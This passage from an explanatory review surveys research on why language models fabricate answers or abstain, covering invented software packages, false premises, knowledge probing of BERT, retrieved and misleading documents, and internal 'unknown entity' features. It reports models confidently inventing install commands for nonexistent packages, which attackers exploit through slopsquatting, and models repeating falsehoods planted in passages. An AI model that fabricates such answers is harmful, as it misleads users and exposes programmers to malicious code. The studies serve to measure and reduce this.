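Further training runs of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with different sets of examples gave some of the most direct evidence so far about what causes fabrication. Training on only valid images raised the mirage rate from 45% to 96%. Adding refusals of unanswerable text questions lowered it only to 77%, while the full mixture of valid, blank and wrong images lowered it to 6%. In this model, training on ordinary question answering made fabrication worse, and general training in refusal didn't carry over well to missing visual evidence.

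An instruction to answer directly also raised the same model's mirage rate from 45% to 90%. After TIDE training, the instruction raised the rate only from 14% to 16%, which suggests that training can make a model abstain reliably even when the prompt asks for a direct answer.

### Software packages that don't exist

Programmers use packages, ready-made code that they download by name from public registries. Asking a model to use a particular package implies that the package exists. If it doesn't, and the model makes up installation instructions for it, an attacker can register the name and upload malicious code under it. This is called slopsquatting.

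Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026), in *Refusing the Impossible*, gave 17 open-weight models 270 programming requests that nobody could fulfil as written. Some named packages or features that don't exist, others asked for something mathematically impossible, and a smaller group contained problems such as misspelled names. The models wrote code with no real basis in 54% of replies and refused in 31%. Most of the rest were sensible answers, such as code that silently corrected a misspelling. On 91 similar requests that were possible, the models refused only once in 1,547 replies, so a general habit of refusing can't explain the refusals on the impossible requests.

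How often models made up code for nonexistent software depended heavily on where the software supposedly came from. They did so for 94% of requests that named an invented package from npm, the main JavaScript registry, compared with 87% for Rust packages, 76% for C header files, 63% for both Go and Python modules, and 33% for Java programming interfaces. The five largest models made up code less often, but their rates followed the same order, from 87% for npm down to 15% for Java. The npm rate may be highest because npm holds a huge number of small packages, so an unfamiliar name there is less suspicious. The npm result is based on only twelve invented names, but for each of ten names, at least 16 of the 17 models made up code.

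DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model tested, supplied an install command, example code, configuration options and a security tip when asked for help with the invented package "dotenv-vault-lite". MiniMax-M3, which had the lowest fabrication rate, described another invented package as a Microsoft product. Details like these give a programmer less reason to check whether the package is real.

Larger models were much better at recognizing impossible tasks, with fabrication falling from 84% among the smallest models to 32% among the largest. For plausible but nonexistent software, it fell only from 88% to 61%. A model can work out that an algorithm would break a known mathematical limit, but it would have to check the registry to learn whether anyone has published a package under a certain name.

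The researchers also varied how each request began. The table covers all 270 impossible requests, not only those for packages.

| How the request was framed | Requests | Fabrication rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example for internal documentation | 23 | 64% | 52–76% |
| Modernizing a service | 26 | 63% | 51–75% |
| "Here's a task" | 31 | 61% | 51–70% |
| Bare instruction | 30 | 58% | 48–68% |
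| "My tech lead asked me to" | 29 | 56% | 47–65% |
| "I'm on a deadline" | 24 | 52% | 42–62% |
| "Let's pair on this" | 24 | 50% | 38–62% |
| "How can I", with a minimal working example | 21 | 49% | 38–60% |
| "Quick question, how do I" | 30 | 44% | 33–54% |
| "I'm learning" the language | 32 | 43% | 32–53% |

Dasu and colleagues conclude that models fabricate more when a request sounds like routine, approved work than when it sounds like a question. The documentation framing had a fabrication rate 21 points higher than the last two framings in the table, with a 95% confidence interval of 8 to 34 points.

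That comparison sets the highest of ten rates against the two lowest, so it probably exaggerates the difference. The three framings phrased as questions average 45%, and the other seven average 58%. Each request also appeared in only one framing, so some framings may have received harder requests. The order of the framings stayed the same after the researchers adjusted for the type of request, but that adjustment can't remove differences between individual requests. Putting every request into all ten framings would avoid the problem. The table is moderate evidence that presenting a task as already settled makes models less likely to question it.

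### False premises in ordinary questions

Even small language models vary widely in how often they accept a false premise in a text question. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (2026) tested a language model that runs on users' own devices with 110 false-premise questions, such as requests for a property of something that doesn't exist. The model confidently made up an answer to 69% of them. Among comparable small models, the rate was about 26% for Gemma and 7% for Ministral. The on-device model refused only 0.7% of answerable questions, so it evidently didn't distinguish well between the two kinds of question. The other models had no extra clues, so a false premise doesn't force a model of this size to make up an answer.

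Entities that researchers invent may be easier to spot than the mistakes people make without noticing. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) used 1,000 real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Half of the questions contained a false assumption, and the models answered those as fluently as the others.

Asking the models directly whether each question's assumptions were sound barely helped. Four models scored between 0.64 and 0.67 at telling sound questions from faulty ones, and a fifth scored 0.43, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, rated the soundness of the sound questions at 0.93 on average and the faulty ones at 0.84. The models mostly fail to detect the faulty assumptions in these cases, so the problem isn't that the prompt leaves no room for an objection.

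*AbstentionBench* covers six reasons for a model to abstain from answering, including false premises, missing context and questions to which nobody knows the answer. In 2025, Kirichenko and colleagues used it to test 20 models on more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. The models did well on questions with no known answer but struggled with false premises and missing details. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than small ones.

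Two reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, abstained less often than the ordinary models from which their developers had built them, with an average drop of 24%. They often made up the missing context, and sometimes gave a definite answer after expressing uncertainty in their reasoning. Letting them reason for longer generally improved accuracy but made abstention worse.

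For part of this test, the researchers deleted everything from math problems except the final question. A model trained only on solvable problems has learned that there is always a number to find, so it may treat these as solvable too. The researchers also tested the model Tülu 3 after each stage of its training and found that rewarding it for verifiably correct answers made it abstain less often. This result fits Kalai and colleagues' account of why models guess, but it comes from a single family of models.

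The 24% figure is an average over many kinds of question, so it is weak evidence about false premises in particular. OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model, did better than GPT-4o on two of the false-premise datasets. The models are also old, and nobody appears to have published a rerun of the whole benchmark on the leading models of late 2026.

Later tests indicate that reasoning training can weaken abstention, but doesn't do so in every model. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) also found that reasoning models fail to abstain, and reports that they register internally that a problem has no solution. Among Dasu and colleagues' models, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model fabricated on 68% of impossible requests, compared with 37% for an ordinary coding model of the same size. But the model with the lowest rate, MiniMax-M3 at 23%, also reasons before answering. Its caution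 was partly a drawback, because it sometimes used up its whole text allowance on reasoning and never gave an answer. In Eliav's experiment, current models invented nothing when asked about facts missing from a text.

### Which signs of absence models notice

In *Knowing When Not to Answer*, Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste (2026) altered questions about pictures and long documents in 22 ways to make them unanswerable. With ordinary prompts, GPT-5 abstained on 5% of the unanswerable picture questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1%. Asking for step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference. A strong warning about the consequences of wrong answers raised abstention to 37% for GPT-5 and 42% for Claude. Accuracy on answerable questions fell from 68% to 62% for GPT-5 and by one point for Claude.

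Even with the warning, Claude detected some kinds of alteration far more often than others. The table also includes similar contrasts from two other studies. Each percentage is the share of replies that abstained, flagged the problem or otherwise avoided a fabrication. The studies used different definitions, so only the two percentages in the same row can be compared.

| Study and model | Noticed more often | Noticed less often |
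|---|---|---|
| Madhusudhan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, pictures | Question rewritten to ask for unavailable information: 79% | Part of the picture masked or cropped: 26% |
| Madhusudhan and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5, documents | Relevant evidence removed: 86% | Contradictory information added: 38% |
| Dasu and colleagues, 17 models | Misspelled name of a real package: 86% | Plausible name of a nonexistent npm package: 6% |
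| Madiraju, Gemma-4-E2B | Question asks for the missing fact: 87% | Question states the missing fact as given: 49% |

Models noticed a problem more often when the prompt looked broken or incomplete than when it still contained information they could use to answer. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (Madiraju, 2026), in the last row, tested this idea by changing only how a question presents an unsupported fact. A related experiment added an unsupported statement to math problems given to four small models. When a problem about a man called Jones included the useless claim that he was born in Ohio, a model replied that it had no financial information and couldn't calculate his income. When the problem instead claimed that he sold each item for $3, the model multiplied by 14 and answered $42. The four models flagged a problem 8 to 30 percentage points less often when the claim was usable.

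The prompt supplied the price, so strictly speaking the model didn't fabricate it. Madiraju acknowledges that accepting a figure from the person asking is often reasonable, and the models had no instruction to rely only on the original problem. The result is more worrying when the figure comes from a faulty search or another program, because the model may then build on an error as if it were a fact.

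Blank images seem to be an exception to the pattern. A person would easily see that a black rectangle provides no evidence, yet before training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B produced mirages for 74% of blank images and only 24% to 38% of wrong ones. Some of that gap comes from scoring, since Ahmed and colleagues didn't count a reply as a mirage if it described what a wrong image really showed, and a blank image has nothing to describe. A written notice may be clearer to a model, like the one on Usman's support tickets, where none of the Claude models fabricated.

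A format can also require a model to state its confidence. Madhusudhan and colleagues had models rate their confidence from 1 to 5 alongside each answer, and counted a rating of 3 or lower as an abstention. This revealed uncertainty that was missing from GPT-5's ordinary answers. Its abstention rate on unanswerable document questions rose from 2% to 59%, while its accuracy on answerable ones fell by only about one point. The researchers picked the cutoff that worked best on these same questions, so it may work less well on new ones.

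Madiraju found the opposite when Gemma-4-E2B had to label each question as one to answer, ask about or reject before responding. Its accuracy on answerable questions fell from 61% to 39%, and the share of contradictory questions it correctly rejected fell from 30% to 5%. This was one prompt on one small model, but developers who add a slot for objections should test it on answerable questions too.

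## Tests that separate guessing from recalling and looking up

A model can fill a slot with a fact it recalls, a fact it finds in a supplied document, or a guess, and the answer looks the same in each case. To find out which of these the model used, researchers remove or replace part of the prompt and see whether the answer changes. They ran some of the clearest experiments of this kind in response to the claim that language models could serve as databases of facts.

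### BERT as a knowledge base

In *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019), Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues turned known facts into statements with a missing word, such as "Dante was born in ___". They scored each model by how highly it ranked the right word within a fixed vocabulary, and assumed that a model with higher rankings had stored more facts. BERT-large, a model trained to restore hidden words anywhere in a text, did about as well as systems trained for the task. *How to Query Language Models?* (2021) describes the score as a lower bound on the facts stored in BERT, because a different wording might bring out facts that the first one missed.

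That reasoning assumes that a right answer shows knowledge, but a right answer can also come from clues in the question. *K-Adapter* (2020) explains that later researchers made a harder version of the test by leaving out questions that were easy to answer from names alone. *CoLAKE* (2020) reports that BERT's score on the harder version fell from 32.5% to 23.3% for one collection of facts and from 11.4% to 5.7% for another.

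### Removing the subject

Cao, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?*, looked for a more general kind of guessing. They took a statement such as "Steve Jobs was born in ___" and hid the name as well, which left "___ was born in ___". BERT-large's probabilities for the second gap, based only on this template, form the prompt-only distribution. They compared this distribution with the answers BERT gave when the names were included. In more than half of the relations they tested, such as place of birth or employer, the correlation between the two was above 0.6, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

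The correlation could be high even if a model recalled facts correctly. If most people in a test were born in London, a model that recalled their birthplaces would often answer "London", and so would a model given only the template. The researchers therefore built a second test with the same 41 relations, in which every possible answer to a relation was correct equally often. The table shows averages across relations.

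| Measure | Original test | Evenly spread test |
|---|---|---|
| Questions covered by the most common right answer | 22.04% | 1.68% |
| Questions covered by the five most common right answers | 48.03% | 7.78% |
| Replies taken up by BERT's five favorite answers | 57.93% | 52.18% |
| Replies that were correct | 30.36% | 16.47% |

The correct answers changed completely, but BERT's answers stayed much the same. On the test with evenly spread answers, BERT's five most frequent answers made up 52% of its replies, though no five answers could be correct for more than about 8% of the questions. At least 44% of its replies must therefore have been wrong, whatever BERT had learned about the individual subjects.

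The table also shows that the original score required little knowledge. A program that ignored the subject and always gave the most common answer would have scored 22% on the original test, only 8 points below BERT. It would have scored less than 2% on the second test, so BERT's 16% shows that the subjects influenced its answers. Cao and colleagues call this "guided guessing", in which the template suggests the likely answers and the subject changes their probabilities somewhat. The fall from 30% to 16% may exaggerate the role of luck, because spreading the answers evenly also increases the share of rare ones, which BERT had probably seen less often in training.

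### Better templates and worked examples

Researchers had been looking for templates that extracted more facts from BERT. Cao and colleagues found that some of the successful ones had little to do with the fact in question. BERT identified people's workplaces correctly 40.25% of the time with the template "x was born in y", but only 11.01% of the time with "x used to work in y". The cities BERT associated with birth happened to match the workplaces in the test much better than the cities it associated with work.

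They measured that match with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they differ. The divergence between the prompt-only distribution and the distribution of right answers was 2.21 for the birth template and 19.07 for the work template. Across three collections of templates, too, those with a smaller divergence scored higher on average.

Some templates may have scored poorly simply because the expected answer didn't fit their grammar. With "x is y citizen", BERT never gave the right country, while with "x returned to y" it did so 43.58% of the time. But "is y citizen" needs a word like "French", and the correct answer in the test was "France", so the zero score doesn't show that BERT lacked knowledge of people's citizenship. In either case, developers can't assume that the template with the highest score brings out the most knowledge.

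Worked examples helped in a similar way. The researchers put ten examples, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii", before each question and made sure that none contained the right answer. Accuracy rose from 30.36% to 36.23%. To see why, they ranked the right answer only against others of the same type, such as a city against other cities. With the examples added, the right answer's rank rose in 33% of cases, fell in 31% and stayed the same in 35%. The examples showed BERT what type of answer to give, such as a city, but were almost no help in choosing the right one. If a slot has no true answer, examples like these could make an invented entry look more appropriate without making it any better supported.

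### Recall, heuristics and guesswork

A correct answer therefore doesn't prove recall. Bronder showed this with missing evidence by pairing each prompt with two hidden versions of the facts, one that made the model's answer correct and one that made it wrong. In 21 of 64 cases that required more evidence, the model gave an unsupported answer. Eleven of those answers were right by accident and ten were wrong, although nothing in the model's input distinguished the two groups.

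A model can also infer an answer from clues, rather than recalling it or picking at random. Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, give the example of completing "Astrid Lindgren was born in" with "Sweden". The model may have learned where Lindgren was born, or that people with Swedish-sounding names tend to be born in Sweden. They call the second method a heuristic, and set out to collect clear cases of each kind from GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models.

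The first test is whether the model completes the statement with a fact of the right type, such as a place, and not with a word like "the". The second is whether the model is confident, judged by asking the same thing in several wordings. An answer counts as confident if it is among the model's top three in at least five wordings, and as a guess if it appears in only one. The last two tests are whether surface clues could explain a confident answer and whether the model is likely to have learned the fact, estimated from Wikipedia page views.

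| Category | What the researchers required | Example from GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|
| Recall | Correct and confident, about a subject with more than 1,000 page views, with no surface clue detected | "Thomas Ong is a citizen of": Singapore |
| Heuristics | Confident, about an invented subject, with one type of surface clue detected | "Hirashima Hideyoshi, who has a citizenship of": Japan |
| Guesswork | Right type but not confident, about a subject with few page views | "Sonar Kollektiv originated in": Russia (the right answer is Berlin) |

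One test for surface clues replaces the subject with "he", "she" or "it". If the model's answer for the named person is also among its ten most likely completions of "She was born in", the template may have produced that answer. Another test prompts the model for the country or city where the name is common. A third checks whether the answer repeats part of the subject, as when GPT-2 XL wrote that the invented Olre Hellspirit was originally from "Hell".

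Saynova and colleagues applied these tests to 1,209 statements that GPT-2 XL completes correctly and that earlier researchers had used to study how models recall facts. They found a possible heuristic for 510 of them, or 42%. In 335 cases the clue came from the template alone, in 155 from the name alone, and in 20 from both.

The 42% can include answers that the model had learned. A model that has learned that someone was born in London will fail the "she" test if London is also a common guess. The tests also miss some heuristics. GPT-2 XL gave 1,771 confident answers about invented subjects for which the tests detected no clue, including "philosophy" as the field of Nina Schopenhauer. The table's example of recall may also be a guess, since Ong is a common surname in Singapore. The categories are therefore more useful for comparing groups of answers than for deciding where any single answer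 came from.

### How far the BERT result applies to newer models

BERT is far smaller than current chatbots, and it fills gaps in text instead of writing replies. Cao and colleagues left models that generate text to future work. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence about newer models, although it didn't remove the subject from the question. It tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia.

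The paper distinguishes between storing a fact and being able to recall it. A model counts as having stored, or "encoded", a fact if it can supply the fact when given the original Wikipedia text leading up to it, typically about 100 words. It counts as knowing the fact if it can also answer four separate questions about it, getting each one right in more than half of its graded replies. For example, two questions might ask which club hosted the band Oasis's first gig, and the other two which band played its first gig at that club.

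The strongest models had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but without reasoning first they failed to recall a quarter to a third of them. Obscure facts were the hardest to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of the facts from the most visited pages and 94.5% of those from the least visited, but it could directly recall 84.6% of the popular facts it had encoded and only 63.3% of the obscure ones.

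When recall failed, the models seldom left the answer blank. The prompts asked for a short answer and nothing else, and fewer than 5% of the replies were abstentions, partly right answers or answers that couldn't be graded, so most of the remaining failures must have been wrong answers. The researchers didn't compare this format with one that invited the models to say "I don't know", so it's unclear whether the format was the cause.

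The results suggest that guessing from templates explains far less of what GPT-5 gets right about Wikipedia subjects than it did for BERT. The researchers used a model to select facts that are hard to guess, so it is hard to score well without having learned them. Rewording a question also had no significant effect in any of 104 statistical comparisons. This is consistent with the large differences between BERT's templates, because those templates often asked about something else, such as a birthplace instead of a workplace.

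Calderon and colleagues left out facts that are easy to guess, which also excluded the cases in which a model is most likely to fill a slot with a plausible guess. Guessing can still affect their measure of encoding, since 100 words of context can contain clues. The study is good evidence that current models have learned an enormous number of facts, but weaker evidence about how they fill a slot for a fact they haven't learned.

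Reasoning before answering helped the models recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly. For facts they hadn't encoded, it helped with only 5% to 20%. If reasoning mainly produced better guesses, it should have helped at more similar rates for both kinds of fact, so most of the gain probably came from better recall.

A list of options helped too. GPT-5 directly recalled 82.9% of the facts it had encoded when the question followed the order of the original text, and 74% when the order was reversed. On multiple-choice questions, none of the models did noticeably worse when the order was reversed. A list of options can therefore raise accuracy by helping a model identify a fact it has learned but can't produce unaided.

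The BERT result seems to apply best to small models and obscure subjects. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026) tested how well 38 models recalled scholarly references and found that recall improved with model size and with how much the training data covered the topic. Below a certain level, the models produced made-up references that followed a template ("a floor of templated fabrication"). Larger models mainly extended recall to less-cited work. Size and coverage explained about 60% of the variation among the 16 models used to fit the curve.

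Even at that floor, a guess may contain some knowledge. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) found that some small models almost never produced the right author for a book or the right founder for a company. Yet every model assigned the right name a higher probability than a random wrong name at least half the time in every category. Chance alone would give a rate of half, so the evidence for partial knowledge is strongest where the rate was well above half. A random name may also be implausible for other reasons.

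Some researchers grade a model's recall by asking the same question many times. In *When to Trust Context* (2025), a model answers each question 32 times without documents. The fact counts as "highly known" if at least 85% of the answers are right and "unknown" if none are. This is more informative than a single attempt, but a model that strongly prefers one answer based on the prompt alone can make the same lucky guess 32 times.

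### What a supplied document changes

To see what document retrieval adds, Cao and colleagues gave BERT a retrieved paragraph before each question. Accuracy rose from 34.83% to 64.13% on questions whose paragraph contained the answer, and fell slightly, from 25.37% to 23.26%, on those whose paragraph was on the right subject but lacked the answer.

A document can help without stating the answer word for word. When the researchers hid the answer wherever it appeared in the paragraphs, overall accuracy was 35.66%, compared with 30.36% without any paragraphs. Most of the improvement came from cases where BERT could predict the hidden word from the surrounding text.

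*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a question as having sufficient context if the documents provided support a plausible answer to it. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the true answer, so a system can use it before replying. When Gemini 1.5 Pro applied the test automatically, its verdicts matched human labels on 93% of 115 difficult examples.

Supplying documents made the leading models of the time less likely to abstain. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without documents and 52% with them. GPT-4o's rate fell from 34.4% to 31.2%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 18.6%. Gemini must have been able to answer some of the questions without documents, so its 100% rate probably reflects how it interpreted the prompt. Some of the decline was desirable, because many of the documents contained the answer. But when the documents were insufficient,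 the models tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained.

The models also gave right answers to 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient documents. Joren and colleagues think that the models already knew most of these answers, but list other explanations too. A guess on a yes-or-no question has a 50% chance of being right. Sometimes the documents supplied half of the answer and the model recalled the other half, for example when the documents named the actress in a film but not her role in a television series. A right answer can therefore combine a document, recall and luck, so it is hard to say that the model only looked it up.

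The researchers combined the sufficiency verdict with the model's own confidence to decide when a system should withhold an answer. This raised the share of correct answers among the questions the system still answered by up to 10 percentage points compared with using confidence alone. The simpler rule of abstaining whenever the documents were insufficient would have discarded every correct answer the model gave in those cases.

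### Missing documents and misleading ones

A document can meet this definition of sufficiency and still be false. Setiawan (2026), in *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context*, compared false documents with missing ones by asking the same questions in several conditions. In one, all five passages were relevant and supported the right answer. In another, none of the five contained the right answer. In a third, one passage supported a wrong answer because software had replaced the right name, date or number. For example, one altered passage said that Anne Archer, rather than Tami Lynn, sang a particular song.

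Three small models, with 3.8 to 8 billion parameters, replied in JSON with a field set to "answer" or "abstain". Constrained decoding enforced the schema, so the models could always abstain in a valid reply. The table gives average results with and without an instruction to abstain if the passages contained too little information.

| Instruction | Answered with supportive passages | Answered with a misleading passage |
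|---|---|---|
| No guidance on abstaining | 91.7% | 58.2% |
| Abstain if information is insufficient | 79.3% | 41.6% |

When the answer was missing and the instruction was present, no model answered more than 1% of the questions in either question set. With a misleading passage and the same instruction, 63% of the answers given repeated the planted falsehood, and 3% were correct. The repeated falsehoods aren't fabrications, because the input supported them. The models had also been told to answer only from the passages, so a model that gave the planted answer was arguably following instructions. Setiawan therefore describes the instruction as a check on whether there is enough information, which can't detect that the information is wrong.

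The results for missing answers are more relevant to filling slots, and they differ sharply from Usman's. In his experiment, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B fabricated every time, even though every field had an escape option. Here, the same two models answered at most 3.6% of the questions whose answers were missing, even without guidance on abstaining. This may be because a single decision about the whole reply is easier to use than a separate escape option in each field. The tasks also differ, since like counts offer clues about people's reactions, while an unrelated passage offers none about a singer's name. Running Usman's task with a decision field would show which difference matters.

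When the passages were supportive, many of the answers that the models withheld because of instructions to abstain had been correct. A stricter system also asked each question without documents and abstained if the model confidently gave a different answer. This reduced the answer rate with misleading passages to 13.3%, but discarded about half of the correct answers the system would otherwise have given from supportive passages.

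### When the conversation already contains an answer

A slot may already be filled from earlier in a conversation. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) asked four open-weight models difficult research questions without documents and collected their wrong answers. They then put each model's own wrong answer into a new conversation as the assistant's hesitant guess, the assistant's confident statement, or the claim of a user who was certain and asked for confirmation. A fourth version left the wrong answer out. The documents that followed contained no answer, part of the evidence, or the answer itself.

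This table shows how often the models abstained, averaged over the versions of the conversation.

| Model | No documents | Related documents without the answer | Part of the evidence | Documents with the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.5% | 57.8% | 42.6% | 1.3% |
| Qwen3.5 35B | 2.0% | 41.8% | 27.9% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 29.0% | 31.9% | 21.2% | 2.4% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 30B | 1.5% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

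Three of the models abstained more often with unhelpful documents than with no documents, the opposite of what Joren and colleagues found. This is partly because the experiment used only questions that the model had already answered wrongly without documents, so abstention without documents was bound to be low. All four models abstained less often when they had part of the evidence than when they had none of it. Nemotron hardly ever abstained, which suggests that supplying documents doesn't make a model cautious if it isn't already inclined to be.

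When the documents didn't contain the answer, an earlier confident statement by the assistant also lowered the abstention rate, by 31.9 percentage points for Gemma and 6.7 points for gpt-oss. Gemma had abstained on 383 of these questions when the conversation contained no earlier answer. With the confident statement added, it still abstained on 190 of those 383 but adopted the wrong answer on 160. A fabricated entry can therefore make a model less likely to abstain later.

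The insistent user had the opposite effect on two models, raising abstention by 41.3 points in gpt-oss and 21.1 points in Qwen3.5, but barely changed Gemma's rate. This version differed from the confident statement in its speaker, its wording and its request for confirmation, and Pagadala and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate these causes. They also counted a reply as an abstention if the model only said that it couldn't confirm the user's answer, so some of the increase may come from the request and not from resistance to pressure. A better test of whether the speaker matters would have the assistant and the user make exactly the same statement, with no request to confirm it.

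In another part of the study, two of the models searched for documents themselves. When a page with the answer was at the top of the first search results, they opened a page with decisive evidence in only 36% to 46% of runs. A record showing that a model searched, or even that the right page appeared in its results, is therefore weak evidence that its answer came from that page.

### Checking where an answer came from

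Developers can run similar checks without access to a model's internals. Suppose a model fills in "Field: history" for an obscure scholar, perhaps with a document about her in the prompt.

| Change to the prompt | If the answer stays the same | If the answer changes |
|---|---|---|
| Replace her name with "a scholar" | The template is enough to produce it, though the model may also know it | The name contributed something, either as a remembered person or as a clue |
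| Use an invented name of similar origin and period | The style of the name may be enough | The model may know something about this person |
| Remove the document | The model didn't need the document | The document influenced the answer |
| Change her field in the document to "law" | The model isn't following the document on this point | The answer probably comes from the document, if it is now "law" |

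Each check needs several replies, because a model's answer can change by chance even when the prompt doesn't. The format should stay the same, or the developer won't know whether a new answer comes from the missing information or the new layout. It should also include an option to abstain. Without one, a model that would have abstained once the document is removed has to guess, and the guess may match its earlier answer.

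Telling models to guess can also show how many of a test's questions they can get right without looking anything up. In *Strategic Navigation or Stochastic Search?* (2026), researchers removed the documents from a test of document search and told six leading models to guess if they were uncertain. The models got more than 50% of the yes-or-no and either-or questions right, and the researchers concluded that they must have known some of the answers. But if "yes" is the right answer more often than "no", a model that favors "yes" would beat 50% without knowing any of the answers. Removing the subject from the same questions would help to show whether this had happened. The same problem applies to the guesses models made about missing images.

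With enough questions, a developer can estimate how much of a score comes from recall. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a model without documents gives the right field for 60% of 1,000 real scholars. The developer then replaces each name with an invented one of the same style, tells the model to guess, and finds that 35% of the guesses match the original scholar's field. If the model recalls a share r of the fields and guesses the rest with a success rate g of 0.35, its score c of 0.60 is

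c = r + (1 − r) × g

and therefore

r = (c − g)/(1 − g) = (0.60 − 0.35)/(1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.38.

By this estimate, the model recalls the field of about 38% of the scholars and gets the other 22 points of its score by guessing. The calculation assumes that guesses are equally accurate for scholars the model knows and those it doesn't. If obscure scholars work in more unusual fields, guesses about them will be less accurate, and the model will actually be recalling more than 38%. Running the calculation separately for well-known and obscure scholars would reduce this error.

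## What measurements inside models show

A model may invent a person's birth date because it failed to detect that the person was unfamiliar, or it may have detected this and filled in a date anyway. Researchers can't tell which from the answer alone, so they examine the numbers the model computes while it reads the prompt and writes its answer.

### Features, probes and interventions

A language model represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations, and updates the list in every layer. A feature is a pattern in these numbers that corresponds to something in the text, such as a first name or a mention of sports. Researchers often treat a feature as a direction and measure how active it is by how far the activations extend in that direction.

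A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's activations, such as whether a question has an answer. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain information that predicts this. The model may never use that information, though, and the probe may be detecting something else, such as length if the unanswerable questions in the test happen to be longer.

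In an intervention, researchers change the activations while the model is running and see whether its answer changes. Only this kind of experiment supports a causal claim, because it keeps the prompt and everything else the same. A large enough change almost anywhere in a network can alter the output, so researchers often make an equally large change in a random direction for comparison.

### Directions for known and unknown names

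In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024), Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues looked for features that distinguish familiar names from unfamiliar ones. They asked Gemma 2 models for facts about basketball players, movies, cities and songs. A subject counted as known if the model got at least two facts right and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. Some subjects may be in the wrong group, because a model can guess two facts about a subject it never learned about.

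The researchers found the features with sparse autoencoders, separate networks that rewrite a model's activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. They scored each feature by how much more often it was active on one group than the other. A feature active on 90% of unknown names and 5% of known ones would score 0.85. The features that worked best across all four types of subject were in the middle layers. One in Gemma 2 2B responded to "Michael Jordan" and "12 Angry Men", and its counterpart responded to "Michael Joordan" and "20 Angry Men".

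They then steered the model, which means adding a multiple of a feature's direction to the activations:

new activations = old activations + α × direction

The researchers found the features in the base version of Gemma, which had only been pretrained, but used them to steer the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown subjects, the unmodified model sometimes declined to answer. Adding the "unknown" direction made Gemma 2 2B decline almost every time, and also made it decline a question about a famous basketball player. Adding the "known" direction reduced refusals only slightly, though in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a nonexistent player it had previously declined to describe.

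These additions were about twice as large as the activations, so they show the direction's effect under a strong intervention. A better test of the model's normal behavior was to alter its weights so that no part of the network could write in the "unknown" direction. Refusals fell sharply, which suggests that Gemma 2 2B ordinarily relies on this signal when it abstains. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

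The signal also affects recall. When Gemma answers a question about a person, some parts of the network copy facts from the person's name to the place where the answer begins. Ferrando and colleagues found that these parts pay less attention to unknown names, and that adding the "unknown" direction reduces their attention to known names too. If a model registers a name as unfamiliar and the format still makes it answer, it may therefore have even less information than usual to draw on.

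A short closed answer can also contradict the signal. When the researchers asked the models a yes-or-no question about whether they were sure they knew a given subject, the models leaned toward "yes" even for unknown subjects. Steering with the "known" direction moved them slightly further toward "yes". The lean toward "yes" may be a general preference for that answer, and the experiment didn't include an open version of the question.

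In a separate test, the researchers excluded refusals and compared right answers with wrong ones. A feature in the chat model Gemma 2B was more active just before wrong answers. In ordinary text, it responds to statements saying, for example, that the cause of a fire is under investigation. Given one right and one wrong answer, the feature would be more active before the wrong one about 73% of the time. So some signal of missing knowledge is often present even when the model answers, but it is too unreliable to catch every error. The researchers didn't alter this feature, so the result is only a correlation.

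### A default tendency to decline

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024 (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). They built a more interpretable approximation of the model and used it to trace which features influence one another for a given prompt. These traces are hypotheses about the real model, so the researchers tested them by changing the features in Claude itself.

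One example asks which sport Michael Batkin plays and tells the model to answer in one word. Claude has no information about him and, despite the limit, replied with two sentences of apology and explanation. According to the trace, a group of "can't answer" features caused this reply. Features that respond to any user-assistant conversation activate this group, so declining appears to be the default. Features for unfamiliar names strengthen the group's activity, and they too appear to be active by default whenever the prompt contains a name.

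Michael Jordan's name activates features for known people and known answers, which suppress the "can't answer" features. Other features can then promote the answer "Basketball". Under this account, a model abstains unless something familiar suppresses that default, so it doesn't need to detect that a fact is missing to abstain.

The table shows what happened when the researchers changed these features.

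| Question | Usual reply | Change to the features | New reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin's sport | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | A seemingly random sport, or even chess |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Weaken "known answer" | Sometimes a word such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
| Michael Jordan's sport | "Basketball" | Strengthen "unknown name" | No refusal |
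| A paper by Josh Batson | Declines | Strengthen "known answer" | An invented answer |
| A paper by Andrej Karpathy | Names a paper he didn't write | Weaken "known answer" considerably | Eventually declines |

Most of these results support the account, but the third row doesn't, because the "unknown name" features should have pushed the model toward declining. Lindsey and colleagues also had to change the features far beyond their normal levels to get interesting effects, and they conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

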